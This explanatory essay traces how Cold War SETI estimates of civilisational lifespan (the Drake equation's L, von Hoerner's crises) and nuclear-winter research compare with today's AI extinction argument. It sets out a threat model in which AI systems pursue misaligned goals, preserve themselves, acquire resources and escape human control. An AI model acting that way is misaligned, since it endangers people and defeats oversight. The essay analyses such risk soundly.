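# Nuclear winter and the search for alien civilisations as forerunners of AI extinction arguments

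## The Cold War debates and the AI argument they are compared with

During the Cold War, two groups of scientists studied, for different reasons, how a technologically advanced civilisation might end. Astronomers who searched for radio signals from other worlds needed some idea of how long the senders were likely to last. Two decades later, atmospheric scientists calculated how smoke from a nuclear war would affect sunlight and harvests. A few people took part in both debates, and by 1965 one of the astronomers had listed intelligent machines among the things that could destroy a civilisation.

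The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity is now part of ordinary politics, and the risk is often compared to nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Whether the two are similar in other ways depends on the steps of the AI argument.

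### The AI extinction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies two main routes to extinction in the literature. People could cause it, by accident or on purpose, for instance if AI made it easier to create a lethal pathogen. Or AI systems could escape human control and pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Loss of control is the more prominent worry in the literature, and the term "AI extinction argument" refers to it.

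*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. One chain, which 12 speakers put forward, runs from misaligned goals to extinction. Another, from four speakers, explains why people could not stop a much more intelligent system. Joined together, they give five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems vastly more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that do not fit with human welfare or survival.
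3. Whatever its final goal, such a system will often find it useful to preserve itself and to acquire resources.
4. People will be unable to control, bargain with or resist a system that can predict and exploit them.
5. Most of the goals that such a system could have leave no place for humans, so it will push humanity aside, with extinction or a comparable catastrophe as the result.

The system in this story need not hate people to kill them. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. According to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had suggested a version two years earlier in which the problem was the Riemann hypothesis. In both versions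 the deaths follow from premises 2 and 3: the designers gave the system a goal that left something out, and matter is useful for almost any goal.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave premise 1 its best-known support in 1965. He reasoned that an AI system able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly and far surpass people, a process he called an intelligence explosion. The argument does not strictly need an intelligence explosion, because slower progress would reach the same level. But slower progress would also give people years to notice and correct wrong goals, which would make premise 4 harder to defend.

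Because the conclusion needs all five premises, doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, granting the ones before it, ends up with 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 63% per premise the product is about 10%. So a person can find every step quite uncertain and still arrive at one chance in ten, a risk that hardly anyone would accept from an aircraft or a medicine, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted. (The sum leaves out misuse, which would add to the total.)

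Some specialists give figures of that size or larger. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, the answers suggested that extinction was not their main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the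 existential threat of AI?*.

### Extinction, collapse and permanent stagnation

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced the term "existential risk". He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Large disasters such as the world wars and the Black Death do not qualify, because humanity recovered from them. Bostrom excludes even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which he argues would not permanently thwart humankind. He includes an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it.

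Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts the outcomes more finely, using "technological maturity" as the yardstick. This is a level of control over nature close to the highest feasible. Extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching it, and permanent stagnation means that people survive but never reach it. Collapse is the loss of much of a civilisation's economic and technical capacity. It is not in itself an existential catastrophe, because the survivors may rebuild, but it becomes permanent stagnation if they never do, or if they rebuild and collapse again in an endless cycle. Bostrom thought it natural to expect recovery even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery.

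Popular accounts of nuclear war often confuse the collapse of civilisation with human extinction, though a careful reader can usually tell them apart. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from a nuclear war would bring, in the American Sunday magazine *Parade*. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) reprints the key passage, in which Sagan wrote that there was "little question" that global civilisation would be destroyed, but only "a real possibility" that the human species would die out.

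Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, since he sees no reason why value should follow the boundaries of a biological species. This definition creates a difficulty with AI, because machines that replaced people would also be intelligent and come from Earth. His framework can still count that replacement as a catastrophe because, as he says of any species that might evolve after us, nothing guarantees that successors would have the qualities we value. But that verdict depends on a judgement about the successors. In the AI extinction argument, "extinction" more plainly means the end of human beings, whatever outlives them.

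### SETI and nuclear winter

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, began in 1960 with Frank Drake's Project Ozma. Drake, a radio astronomer at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, aimed an 85-foot dish at two nearby Sun-like stars and listened near the 21-centimetre wavelength at which hydrogen emits. He detected no signal. According to *The Cold War's Impact on SETI* (Cooper, 2025), news of the project reached the Soviet Union about a year later and inspired the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky to write a book on life in the universe. American and Soviet scientists went on to do nearly all of the early searching.

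The search for alien civilisations raised the question of how long civilisations survive, because a search is worthwhile only if other technical civilisations (societies able and willing to signal between the stars) exist at the same time as the searchers. In 1961 Drake wrote an equation to estimate how many technical civilisations the Galaxy holds. Its last term, L, is the average number of years for which such a civilisation can communicate. Less than a year later, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

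L is a blunter measure than Bostrom's categories, because from another star a civilisation that has died out looks the same as one that has collapsed or only stopped transmitting. If machines replaced their makers and kept the transmitters running, L would include those years too. An astronomer could therefore regard the arrival of intelligent machines as a civilisation's best chance of a long life, even if the makers did not survive.

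Nuclear weapons came up often in these discussions. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, describes a Soviet-American conference held in Byurakan, Armenia, in September 1971. James Elliot, an astronomer at Cornell University, proposed that the superpowers combine their arsenals in a single explosion far from Earth, so that distant observers might detect the X-rays. This would also have disposed of the weapons. The participants spent an afternoon discussing how AI might transform or destroy the world. Charbonneau argues that the astronomers had begun to project earthly fears on to the sky and treat them as forecasts. If she is right, their remarks on dying civilisations are not evidence about alien societies, which they had never observed, but are still evidence of how people reasoned about survival in the nuclear age.

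The study of nuclear winter had a firmer physical basis. In the theory, soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and weakens sunlight, causing failed harvests and famine. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks opened the discussion in 1982 by calculating how much smoke wartime fires would produce. The TTAPS study, named after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, followed in 1983. Beard and Bronson point out that the idea was easier to believe because Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sunlight and killed off the dinosaurs.

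| Year | Debate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | SETI | Enrico Fermi asks where the aliens are, a puzzle that others later name the Fermi paradox |
| 1960 | SETI | Drake carries out Project Ozma |
| 1961 | SETI | Drake presents his equation at Green Bank |
| 1964 | SETI | Soviet scientists hold their own meeting at Byurakan |
| 1965 | Machine intelligence | Shklovsky warns of a crisis that artificial beings could bring on; Good describes the intelligence explosion |
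| 1966 | SETI | Shklovsky and Sagan publish *Intelligent Life in the Universe* |
| 1971 | SETI | American and Soviet scientists meet at Byurakan |
| 1982 | Nuclear winter | Crutzen and Birks publish their smoke calculation |
| 1983 | Nuclear winter | The TTAPS study appears in *Science*; Sagan sets out its policy implications in *Foreign Affairs* |
| 1984 | Ethics of extinction | The philosopher Derek Parfit publishes *Reasons and Persons* |
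| 2002 | Existential risk | Bostrom introduces the term |

### The people in both debates

Carl Sagan (1934–1996) is the most direct link. He read Shklovsky's book, corresponded with him across the Iron Curtain and looked for an American publisher. Sagan added so much material that the English version, *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, became a joint work. In it they asked whether technical civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after they learn to communicate by radio between the stars. Seventeen years later Sagan co-wrote TTAPS. He and the biologist Paul Ehrlich also organised a conference on what a nuclear war would do to living things, and the resulting book, *The Cold and the Dark* (1984), brought the idea of nuclear winter to a wide public.

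Shklovsky (1916–1985), who had no such second career in climate science, is important for his role in Soviet SETI. Cooper, drawing on Charbonneau's research, presents Soviet SETI as largely his creation, because senior figures in the Soviet system decided what their students could work on and Shklovsky chose to back his students' work on SETI. He also thought about the end of civilisations in more general terms than his American colleagues usually did, as a series of crises that any developing society must pass through.

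Philip Morrison (1915–2005) supervised the construction of the bomb that exploded over Nagasaki, Charbonneau writes, and afterwards saw the damage as a member of the Manhattan Project's survey team. He became a lifelong advocate of disarmament and helped to found the Federation of American Scientists. In 1959 he and the physicist Giuseppe Cocconi published a proposal that astronomers listen for alien signals near the hydrogen wavelength. Morrison called SETI the "archaeology of the future" because he thought an older civilisation would show us what we could become.

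The two Green Bank radio astronomers differed in temperament. Drake (1930–2022) wrote in 1992 that he fully expected aliens to leave us "vast libraries of useful information". Sebastian von Hoerner (1919–2003), a German who joined the observatory in the 1960s, was gloomier. In 1961 he published estimates of how long technical civilisations last before they destroy themselves, degenerate or lose interest.

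### What makes an idea a forerunner

Cold War sentences that sound like present warnings about AI are easy to find. How much the resemblance matters is difficult to say, and depends largely on which of three relations between the Cold War debates and the AI argument a historian has in mind.

Two arguments merely resemble each other when they share only a theme or image. Quoting them side by side is enough to show this, but the resemblance proves little, because the theme may be far older than either argument. Beard and Bronson, for example, trace the idea that self-improving machines could cause human extinction to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler.

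Two arguments share reasoning if they have the same structure, whether or not one influenced the other. Showing this requires laying out both arguments premise by premise and checking that the corresponding steps play the same role. The match can be partial. For example, a Cold War author might have held something like premises 1 and 4 of the AI extinction argument without having thought of premise 3.

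Documenting that an idea passed from one debate to the other requires a citation, a quotation or a person's own account of where they got it. A missing citation is only weak evidence that the idea wasn't passed on. Sagan reached millions of people through television and magazines, and someone who took an idea from him at fifteen may have forgotten the source by forty. A citation doesn't guarantee shared reasoning either, since an author can borrow a phrase for a new use.

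In a 1965 sentence that Charbonneau quotes, Shklovsky warned that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization", that one of them might prove fatal, and that the creation of artificial intelligent beings could set one off. This strikingly resembles the 2023 statement on AI, but the sentence is not enough to show shared reasoning. Shklovsky mentions neither the goals of these beings nor any reason why people could not control them, and only a fuller passage could supply those steps. Documenting his influence would require a later writer on AI risk who cites him or recalls having read him. Such a record exists for a different Cold War idea. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes, with a page reference, the passage from *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone.

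## How long technical civilisations last: the longevity term and the theory of crises

Shklovsky was not the only astronomer who asked what ends a civilisation. Several of his colleagues tried to put numbers on the answer, and they worked with the equation that Drake had presented at Green Bank in November 1961:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that can communicate now. The first six factors multiply to give the number of new ones that appear each year, and multiplying that by L, their average communicating life in years, gives N. In the same way, a town with 100 births a year and an average life of 80 years settles at about 8,000 people.

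Sagan had attended the Green Bank meeting, and he soon published a full set of values that largely agreed with its conclusions. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, reasoned as follows:

| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | New stars per year | 10 | The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old |
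| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 1 | Most stars rotate slowly, probably because they passed their spin to a disc of gas that then formed planets |
| ne | Planets per star that suit life | 1 | The Sun has at least two, Earth and Mars; he halved this to leave out double and multiple stars |
| fl | Fraction of those on which life begins | 1 | Life arose quickly on the young Earth |
| fi | Fraction of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.1 | Intelligence is very useful, but on Earth it appeared late and in only one group of animals able to use tools well |
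| fc | Fraction of those that produce a technical civilisation | 0.1 | The same considerations apply |

The six values multiply to 0.1, or one new civilisation every ten years, so N = 0.1 × L. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars, which makes fp look like a good guess. But Sagan was confident about fl partly because he thought life had probably begun at least twice in the solar system, and nobody has confirmed a second origin.

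A tenfold error in any factor changes N tenfold, so L is mathematically no more important than the others. L stood out because its plausible values covered a wider range. Sagan thought he knew the other factors at least roughly, whereas L could be a few decades or hundreds of millions of years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) recounts that von Hoerner, Shklovsky and Sagan all concluded, soon after Drake presented the equation, that its precision depended mainly on L. Drake himself considered L the most important term, according to a 2023 lecture by Charbonneau reported in Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX*.

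### Sagan's average and the two fates behind it

Sagan had no examples from which to estimate L. Earth had only just become able to communicate, so there was, "fortunately for us, but unfortunately for the discussion", no example of a civilisation that had ended. He therefore considered two extremes. If civilisations destroy themselves within a hundred years of becoming able to communicate, there would be fewer than ten in the Galaxy. If they learn to live with themselves and last more than a hundred million years, there would be more than ten million.

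He needed an average lifetime to choose between them. He thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent of civilisations avoid self-destruction, stay interested in communicating and survive every biological and geological disaster, so he took L to be about ten million years. That makes N about a million, or one civilisation for every 100,000 stars, with the nearest several hundred light years away.

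Hardly any civilisation in this model has a lifetime close to the ten-million-year average. Suppose 5% of civilisations last 200 million years and 95% die within a century. The survivors contribute ten million years to the average and the rest contribute less than a hundred. At any moment the Galaxy then holds about a million old civilisations and fewer than ten in their first century, so an astronomer who picked up a signal would almost certainly be hearing from a survivor. For a civilisation that has only just built radio telescopes, the 5% chance of surviving the first century matters more than the average lifetime.

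Sagan's estimate of a million civilisations in the Galaxy is therefore compatible with very poor odds for Earth. He wrote "at least" a few per cent and may have hoped for much more, but the estimate does not require it. The paper gives little reason to think he was optimistic about human survival, though the average lifetime alone would suggest it.

The long lifetimes also depend on Sagan's claim that a civilisation that survives its first hundred years is unlikely to destroy itself later. He argued that such a society would control its own genetic make-up, and that its technology could cope with earthquakes and mountain building, perhaps even with the Sun's old age. These are reasons to expect protection from nature, but they don't explain why weapons should stop being dangerous after a century. For that, he relied on the possibility that nations would settle their differences permanently.

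He also saw that L might depend on N. A civilisation with many communicating neighbours would be less likely to give up communicating itself, and von Hoerner had suggested that the first interstellar messages would explain how to avoid self-destruction. Civilisations in a crowded Galaxy would therefore live longer and keep it crowded, while those in a nearly empty one would have to survive without such help.

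### Von Hoerner's estimate of 6,500 years

Sagan was partly replying to von Hoerner, whose estimates he called very pessimistic. Von Hoerner had published them in *Science* in 1961, in a paper called *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations*. In a passage that Universe Today quotes, he traced the progress of science and technology largely to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life". Without control, he thought, the fight for supremacy leads to total destruction and the easy life to degeneration. He listed four ways in which a technical civilisation could end and gave each a typical lifetime and a probability:

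| Ending | Typical lifetime (years) | Probability | Contribution to the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration and dying out | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |

The last column adds up to 6,523, which gives his average of about 6,500 years. His estimate has the same structure as Sagan's. Nearly two-thirds of the civilisations destroy themselves within about a century, and together they account for only 23 of the 6,523 years.

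Von Hoerner's and Sagan's estimates of L differ by a factor of about 1,500, mainly because they disagreed about what happens to civilisations that avoid early self-destruction. Von Hoerner need not have thought war more likely than Sagan did, since he put early self-destruction at 65%, and Sagan's average would hold even if the figure were well above 90%. Von Hoerner's four probabilities add up to 100%, so in his scheme every technical civilisation ends eventually, and none lasts much beyond some tens of thousands of years. If he had let just one in a hundred live for 100 million years, his average would have risen from 6,500 years to about a million.

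He concluded that the nearest technical civilisation would be about 1,000 light years away. Because long-lived civilisations transmit for longer, the first one we contacted would most probably be about 12,000 years old, and the chance of finding one at our own stage was only 0.5%. He also supposed that a habitable planet produces about four technical species over its life, hundreds of millions of years apart, so there was a 75% chance that the first species we contacted would not be its planet's first. On this view, another technical species could evolve on a planet even after all higher life there had been destroyed.

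Twelve years later, in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973), von Hoerner set L at 100,000 years, which he admitted was "just a free guess". This gave him 40,000 technical civilisations, with 500 light years between neighbours. His value for L had grown fifteenfold without any new evidence about civilisations, which shows how little constrained it. He defended the guess by pointing out that distance depends only on the cube root of L, so L has to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 before the distance is wrong by a factor of ten. That makes the guess good enough for planning a radio search, but it doesn't help us estimate how long our own civilisation will last.

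### Four crises that every civilisation must face

By the early 1970s von Hoerner had turned his list of endings into a sequence of crises. *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), first published in German in 1972, gives the fullest account. In his view, humanity had just entered two of them, overpopulation and self-destruction. Genetic degeneration would follow after some thousands of years, and stagnation might come at the end.

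He regarded overpopulation as much more serious than most people realised. Over two thousand years the growth rate had risen roughly in step with the number of people, so the population had grown faster than exponentially. If the growth rate is a₀N, where N is here the number of people, then dN/dt = a₀N², and the solution, N = 1/(a₀(t∞ − t)), becomes infinite at a finite date t∞. With 3.73 billion people in 1972, that date was 2026. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had reached the same year in 1960 in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

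The population curve had fitted the data for two thousand years without, as von Hoerner noted, the slightest sign of levelling off. He expected a drastic change within a few decades rather than an infinite population, and thought humanity would either bring it about by great effort or undergo it with great suffering. He also thought governments would have to impose the change, since people who chose to have fewer children would be outbred by those who did not. The year in which the curve predicted an infinite population has now come, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. He was right that the curve had to bend, but growth has fallen from 2% a year to under 1% mostly because couples chose to have fewer children.

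Emigration to other planets would not solve a population crisis. A civilisation that grew by 2% a year and could travel at almost the speed of light would fill 30,000 planets in about 500 years, and after that its frontier could not expand fast enough to keep up with its population. Von Hoerner concluded that every civilisation has to solve the population crisis on its own planet, and he thought the same of later crises.

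To convey the danger of self-destruction, he divided the world's nuclear arsenal by its population and got ten tons of TNT per person, a ball of dynamite two metres across for everyone, "grandmothers, babies and all". This average does not establish that a war could kill everybody, because the weapons would fall on particular targets, not equally on everyone. He had no detailed account of what would kill people far from the targets, but the theory of nuclear winter provided one a decade later.

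His third crisis, genetic degeneration, results from medicine. Doctors keep alive people who would once have died before having children, while harmful mutations keep accumulating, so hereditary disease becomes more common. His remedy was "artificial or at least selective breeding", and he called the question of who would decide on the desirable type "a terrible thought". In 1963, Sagan had described something similar without concern. His long-lived societies exercise "self-selection" on their members, which he counted among the reasons they last so long.

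Stagnation comes from overcoming the other three crises. A civilisation that has learned to fear growth, war and genetic change will prize stability above everything. Von Hoerner called this the crisis to end all crises. He offered a choice between Orwell's *1984*, where terror keeps society stable, and Huxley's *Brave New World*, where breeding does. He argued that selective breeding might make the stagnation irreversible, because people bred to be content won't want to change anything.

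Von Hoerner gave evolutionary reasons to expect the same crises on other planets. He expected overpopulation and degeneration because any successful species has strong urges to survive and reproduce, and medicine lets these urges run out of control. He expected war because any species that comes to dominate a planet must have inherited an urge to fight for supremacy. These arguments are stronger than a bare analogy with human history, but they still assume that intelligent life elsewhere is competitive and breeds much as we do. He was sure there would be many more crises that nobody could yet foresee. His list does not include artificial intelligence, though Shklovsky had already named it as a possible crisis.

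He called the sequence "a process of repeated filtering", a phrase that anticipates Robin Hanson's Great Filter. A civilisation's failure in a crisis can be followed by another attempt, by the same species if the failure is small or by a new one if it is severe. Eventually civilisations that have mastered or avoided every crisis occupy all the habitable planets. He thought they might by then be too cautious to do anything an astronomer could see.

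### Small risks over many years

Von Hoerner's most lasting contribution may be a short calculation about war. He credited the idea to the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, to whom he dedicated the 1975 paper. Nuclear peace was stable only for particular types and numbers of weapons. Weapon systems become obsolete after about seven years, and during each replacement there is a time when striking first may look safer than waiting. If q is the chance of a major war at each change, the chance of at least one war within τ years is

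Q(τ) = 1 − (1 − q)^(τ/7)

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one change safely, and the exponent is the number of changes. With q at 10%, the chance of peace is 90% after one change, 81% after two and 48% after seven. Von Hoerner calculated when war becomes more probable than peace for several values of q, and for 10% the answer was about 46 years. Since he was writing in 1972, the formula also gives the chance that the world would have come through to 2026 without such a war:

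| Chance of war at each change of weapons | Years until war is more likely than peace | Chance of no war from 1972 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 67% |
| 10% | 46 | 44% |
| 15% | 30 | 29% |
| 20% | 22 | 18% |
| 25% | 17 | 11% |
| 30% | 14 | 6% |

The 54 years without a nuclear war are thus good evidence against the bottom of the table but very weak evidence against his 10%, because a world that ran that risk would have had a 44% chance of avoiding war for that long.

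The formula gives the risk of war. The risk of extinction also depends on the chance that a war would kill everyone. If that chance were one in ten, a 10% risk of war at each change would mean a 1% risk of extinction. The cumulative risk of extinction would then reach 50% after about 480 years, compared with 46 years for war.

The formula also assumes that q never changes. Under constant risk, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, in which a state that has lasted 300 years is as likely to end in any given year as a new one. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied the lifetimes of empires over three millennia and argued that they follow this distribution, as Sivadas recounts in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*. A later study of pre-modern states instead found, according to Washington State University, that their risk of ending rises steeply over the first two centuries and then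 levels off, which lets a few last much longer than usual.

Neither finding applies directly to nuclear weapons, which no pre-modern state had, and the end of a dynasty is a far smaller event than the end of a species. But how the risk changes over time matters more than its starting value. If the risk stays constant, however low, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, but if it falls fast enough, some civilisations survive for as long as their star allows. Von Hoerner's arithmetic and Sagan's assumption that the danger is over within a century differ on this point, so they could imply the same risk over the next seven years and still give values of L that are millions of years apart.

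The assumption that the changes are independent is also doubtful, partly because a near miss can make governments more careful, as when Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis. A technology that makes one change dangerous may also make the next one dangerous.

Uncertainty about q has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nuclear deterrence is perfectly reliable and a 50% chance that it fails at 20% of changes. The risk at the next change is 10%, as in von Hoerner's example. But the chance of war after 46 years is about 38%, and it never rises above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that deterrence never fails. Each peaceful decade should make you more confident that deterrence is reliable. Compounding an average risk, as the formula does, overstates the cumulative danger whenever people are unsure about the rate.

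Most present estimates of AI risk take another form. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, spread evenly, works out at just over 1% a year, somewhat below the 1.5% a year implied by von Hoerner's example. Continuing at that rate would give even odds after 66 years. The two men feared dangers of similar size, but the extension to 66 years makes little sense because the AI extinction argument mainly concerns one event, the arrival of systems that people cannot control, rather than a recurring threat like arms races.

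In von Hoerner's calculation a single failure is enough, so each further change of weapons raises the total risk, whereas the AI extinction argument needs all its premises to hold, so each further premise lowers it. The same modest probabilities can therefore be alarming in one argument and reassuring in the other.

The AI extinction argument can take von Hoerner's form too, with each new generation of AI models in place of a new weapon system. If every generation had a 1% chance of permanently escaping human control, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after 69 generations. But a constant chance is even less plausible here than for weapons, because a system that can't outwit anyone poses almost no such risk, and the risk presumably grows with capability. A run of harmless releases would therefore be weak evidence about the first system able to overpower its makers. The decades of nuclear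 peace are better evidence, because arsenals able to destroy both superpowers existed throughout the Cold War part of that record.

Some writers now include AI in the Drake equation. *SETI, Civilizational Longevity, and the Drake Equation* argues that civilisations which succumb to AI would have a longevity (L) of only 100 to 200 years. At Sagan's rate of one new civilisation every ten years, the Galaxy would contain ten to twenty of them at a time. That lifetime is close to Sagan's lower extreme and longer than the typical lifetimes von Hoerner gave for civilisations that end in destruction, though he had nuclear war in mind.

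### Falling silent, dying out and standing still

These values of L measure how long a civilisation communicates, which may be much shorter than its life. *Average Lifetime of Technological Civilization*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, lists four ways communication can end. A civilisation may stop trying to communicate after some decades and otherwise carry on, or it may lose the interest or ability over centuries or millennia. It may exhaust its resources and collapse to a pre-technological culture. Or it may end suddenly, for instance in a nuclear war and the nuclear winter that follows. Only the last might mean extinction, and the species could survive even if its civilisation did not.

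Alan Penny, in a piece for Berghahn Books, uses the term "attention span" for the period in which a society cares about making contact. Other authors deliberately ignore the difference between this period and the time a society survives. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* treats the "death" and the "silencing" of a civilisation as synonyms. This doesn't matter when estimating how many signals there are to find, but it is misleading when estimating how many species survive. In von Hoerner's 1961 table, a fifth of all civilisations lose interest in technology and live on, so reading his figure of 6,500 years as a forecast of extinction would wrongly count them as dead.

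A signal can also outlast the civilisation that sent it. Universe Today describes a 2018 study by Claudio Grimaldi, Drake and others, who modelled a civilisation's transmissions as a shell that keeps expanding at the speed of light after the transmitter stops. If civilisations last less than about 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross the Galaxy, the signals that reach Earth may come from senders long extinct, while signals from those still alive have yet to arrive. Detecting a signal would therefore show that a civilisation had existed, but not whether it survived its crises.

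Von Hoerner's irreversible stagnation lies between a civilisation falling silent and dying out. Its members are alive and perhaps content, but their civilisation no longer develops. Bostrom's 2002 paper divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and stagnation fits among the crunches. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into something greater. Bostrom's examples include a misguided world government, or some other static social arrangement, that stops technological progress.

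Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures, the decline in the gene pool that von Hoerner had made his third crisis. He thought the decline was far too slow to matter before other developments made it irrelevant. That is a fair criticism of von Hoerner too, since a civilisation that expects nuclear war within fifty years has little reason to worry about a crisis thousands of years away. The two lists overlap closely, but this shows only shared reasoning, not that Bostrom borrowed from von Hoerner. Worries about degeneration were common long before either man wrote.

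In Bostrom's 2013 classification, the closest match to such a contented society is plateauing, a form of permanent stagnation in which progress levels off for good before humanity reaches technological maturity. Von Hoerner's survivors fit this well, since they give up on great enterprises "long before the technical ability for expansion" exists. *Brave New World* could also count as what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irreparably flawed way. The label depends on how much technology the society acquires before its progress stops.

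Bostrom and von Hoerner meant different things by failure. Bostrom measures an outcome against everything humanity could have become, so a stable, happy society that lasts a million years can count as a catastrophe. Von Hoerner had some sympathy with that view, but he also took stagnation seriously as a solution. "The only really safe way to survival is stagnation", he wrote, adding that ants had not yet died of boredom. The L in the Drake equation would count only the years in which such a society kept its transmitters running.

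Von Hoerner's survivors face a dilemma that has since recurred in debates on AI. A world government strong enough to prevent self-destruction might also be strong enough to prevent all change. Critics of an international halt to advanced AI development can make the same objection, and supporters can reply that a pause, unlike extinction, is reversible. Von Hoerner proposed radio contact as a way out. Civilisations in touch with each other would have the stimulus of competition without its danger, since they could surpass but not kill one another. However, he calculated that two newcomers would need between 2,000 and 6,000 years to find each other. Contact might still relieve a society's boredom after that long, but it would come far too late for one with a 10% risk of war every seven years.

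### One example and no data

The astronomers were open about the weakness of their evidence. Sagan asked his readers to "adopt a skeptical frame of mind". Von Hoerner explained that, for planets, a sample of one (ourselves) gives an estimate of the average but not of the error. The sample is also biased, because nobody could ask the question in a system without planets or life. The evidence for L was weaker still, because our own technical civilisation has not ended, so even the sample of one is incomplete.

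Our failure to detect alien civilisations may be evidence that they don't last long, since long-lived ones ought to be easier to find. Universe Today's *How Long Do Civilisations Last?* reports on a study which concludes that, if short lifespans explain the silence, civilisations cannot last much more than 5,000 years on average. But if intelligent life is very rare or chooses not to transmit, we could hear nothing however long civilisations last.

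In *"L" on Earth*, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2005) asked SETI researchers whether Earth's past civilisations could help them estimate how long technical civilisations last, or were good only as "rhetorical exemplars to shore up a priori beliefs" about whether the search would succeed. She left open the possibility that they could help, since archaeologists were finding recurring patterns of growth and collapse in many parts of the world. But other communicating civilisations might be so unlike any on Earth that the comparison would be irrelevant.

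The following year, in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, Denning (2006) looked at how SETI scientists used history. She observed that they extrapolated more than anthropologists did and preferred single analogies where anthropologists would compare many cultures. She examined plots of human history by three scientists, among them Ray Kurzweil, best known for forecasting a technological "singularity". She argued that numbers and graphs made their versions of the past and future more convincing, because many readers trust a graph more than a sentence. In some cases the scientist seemed to have started with a curve and then picked the events that fitted it.

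Von Hoerner's population curve is a useful test of her criticism because he did not pick convenient milestones. His data were real and the fit was excellent, yet the extrapolation failed within his own century. By contrast, the formula for the risk of war is correct, but its central number, 10%, is an invented example, so the evidence does not support a figure as precise as "46 years".

Charbonneau's charge of projection concerns the source of the guesses as well as the lack of data behind them. The causes of death that authors proposed for alien civilisations have closely followed the worries of their own time. In 1961, a few months after the building of the Berlin Wall, von Hoerner put destruction first. By 1973 he had added overpopulation and was citing *The Limits to Growth*, published the year before. Later authors proposed biotechnology, and then climate change. Charbonneau notes that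 astronomers at a 2022 symposium were discussing how to detect alien pollution. Authors now propose AI as well.

This pattern is good evidence that the authors were drawing on the news, but it does not show that they were wrong. A list of real dangers would also grow with each new technology, since people could not have worried about engineered pathogens before biotechnology existed. The pattern does undermine any claim that astronomy provides independent support for these fears. A writer who takes a fear from Earth, assumes that it applies across the Galaxy and then cites the Galaxy as a reason to be afraid is arguing in a circle.

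Machine intelligence is a particularly clear case, because it has pushed estimates of L in both directions. Denning noted in 2005 that speculation about aliens who live on as machines had tended to increase them. *SETI, Civilizational Longevity, and the Drake Equation* instead uses machines as a reason to cut L to a century or two. The reversal came from different assumptions about whether machines would continue a civilisation or end it, not from new observations of the sky.

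Defenders of the equation reply that Drake never meant it as a forecast. Charbonneau herself describes it as a way to help SETI scientists organise their discussions, and Universe Today calls it a summary of the challenges the search faces. On this defence, L stands for something nobody knows, and writing it down at least shows what one would have to find out. Breaking the AI extinction argument into premises helps in the same way, because two people who disagree about the conclusion can identify which step they disagree on.

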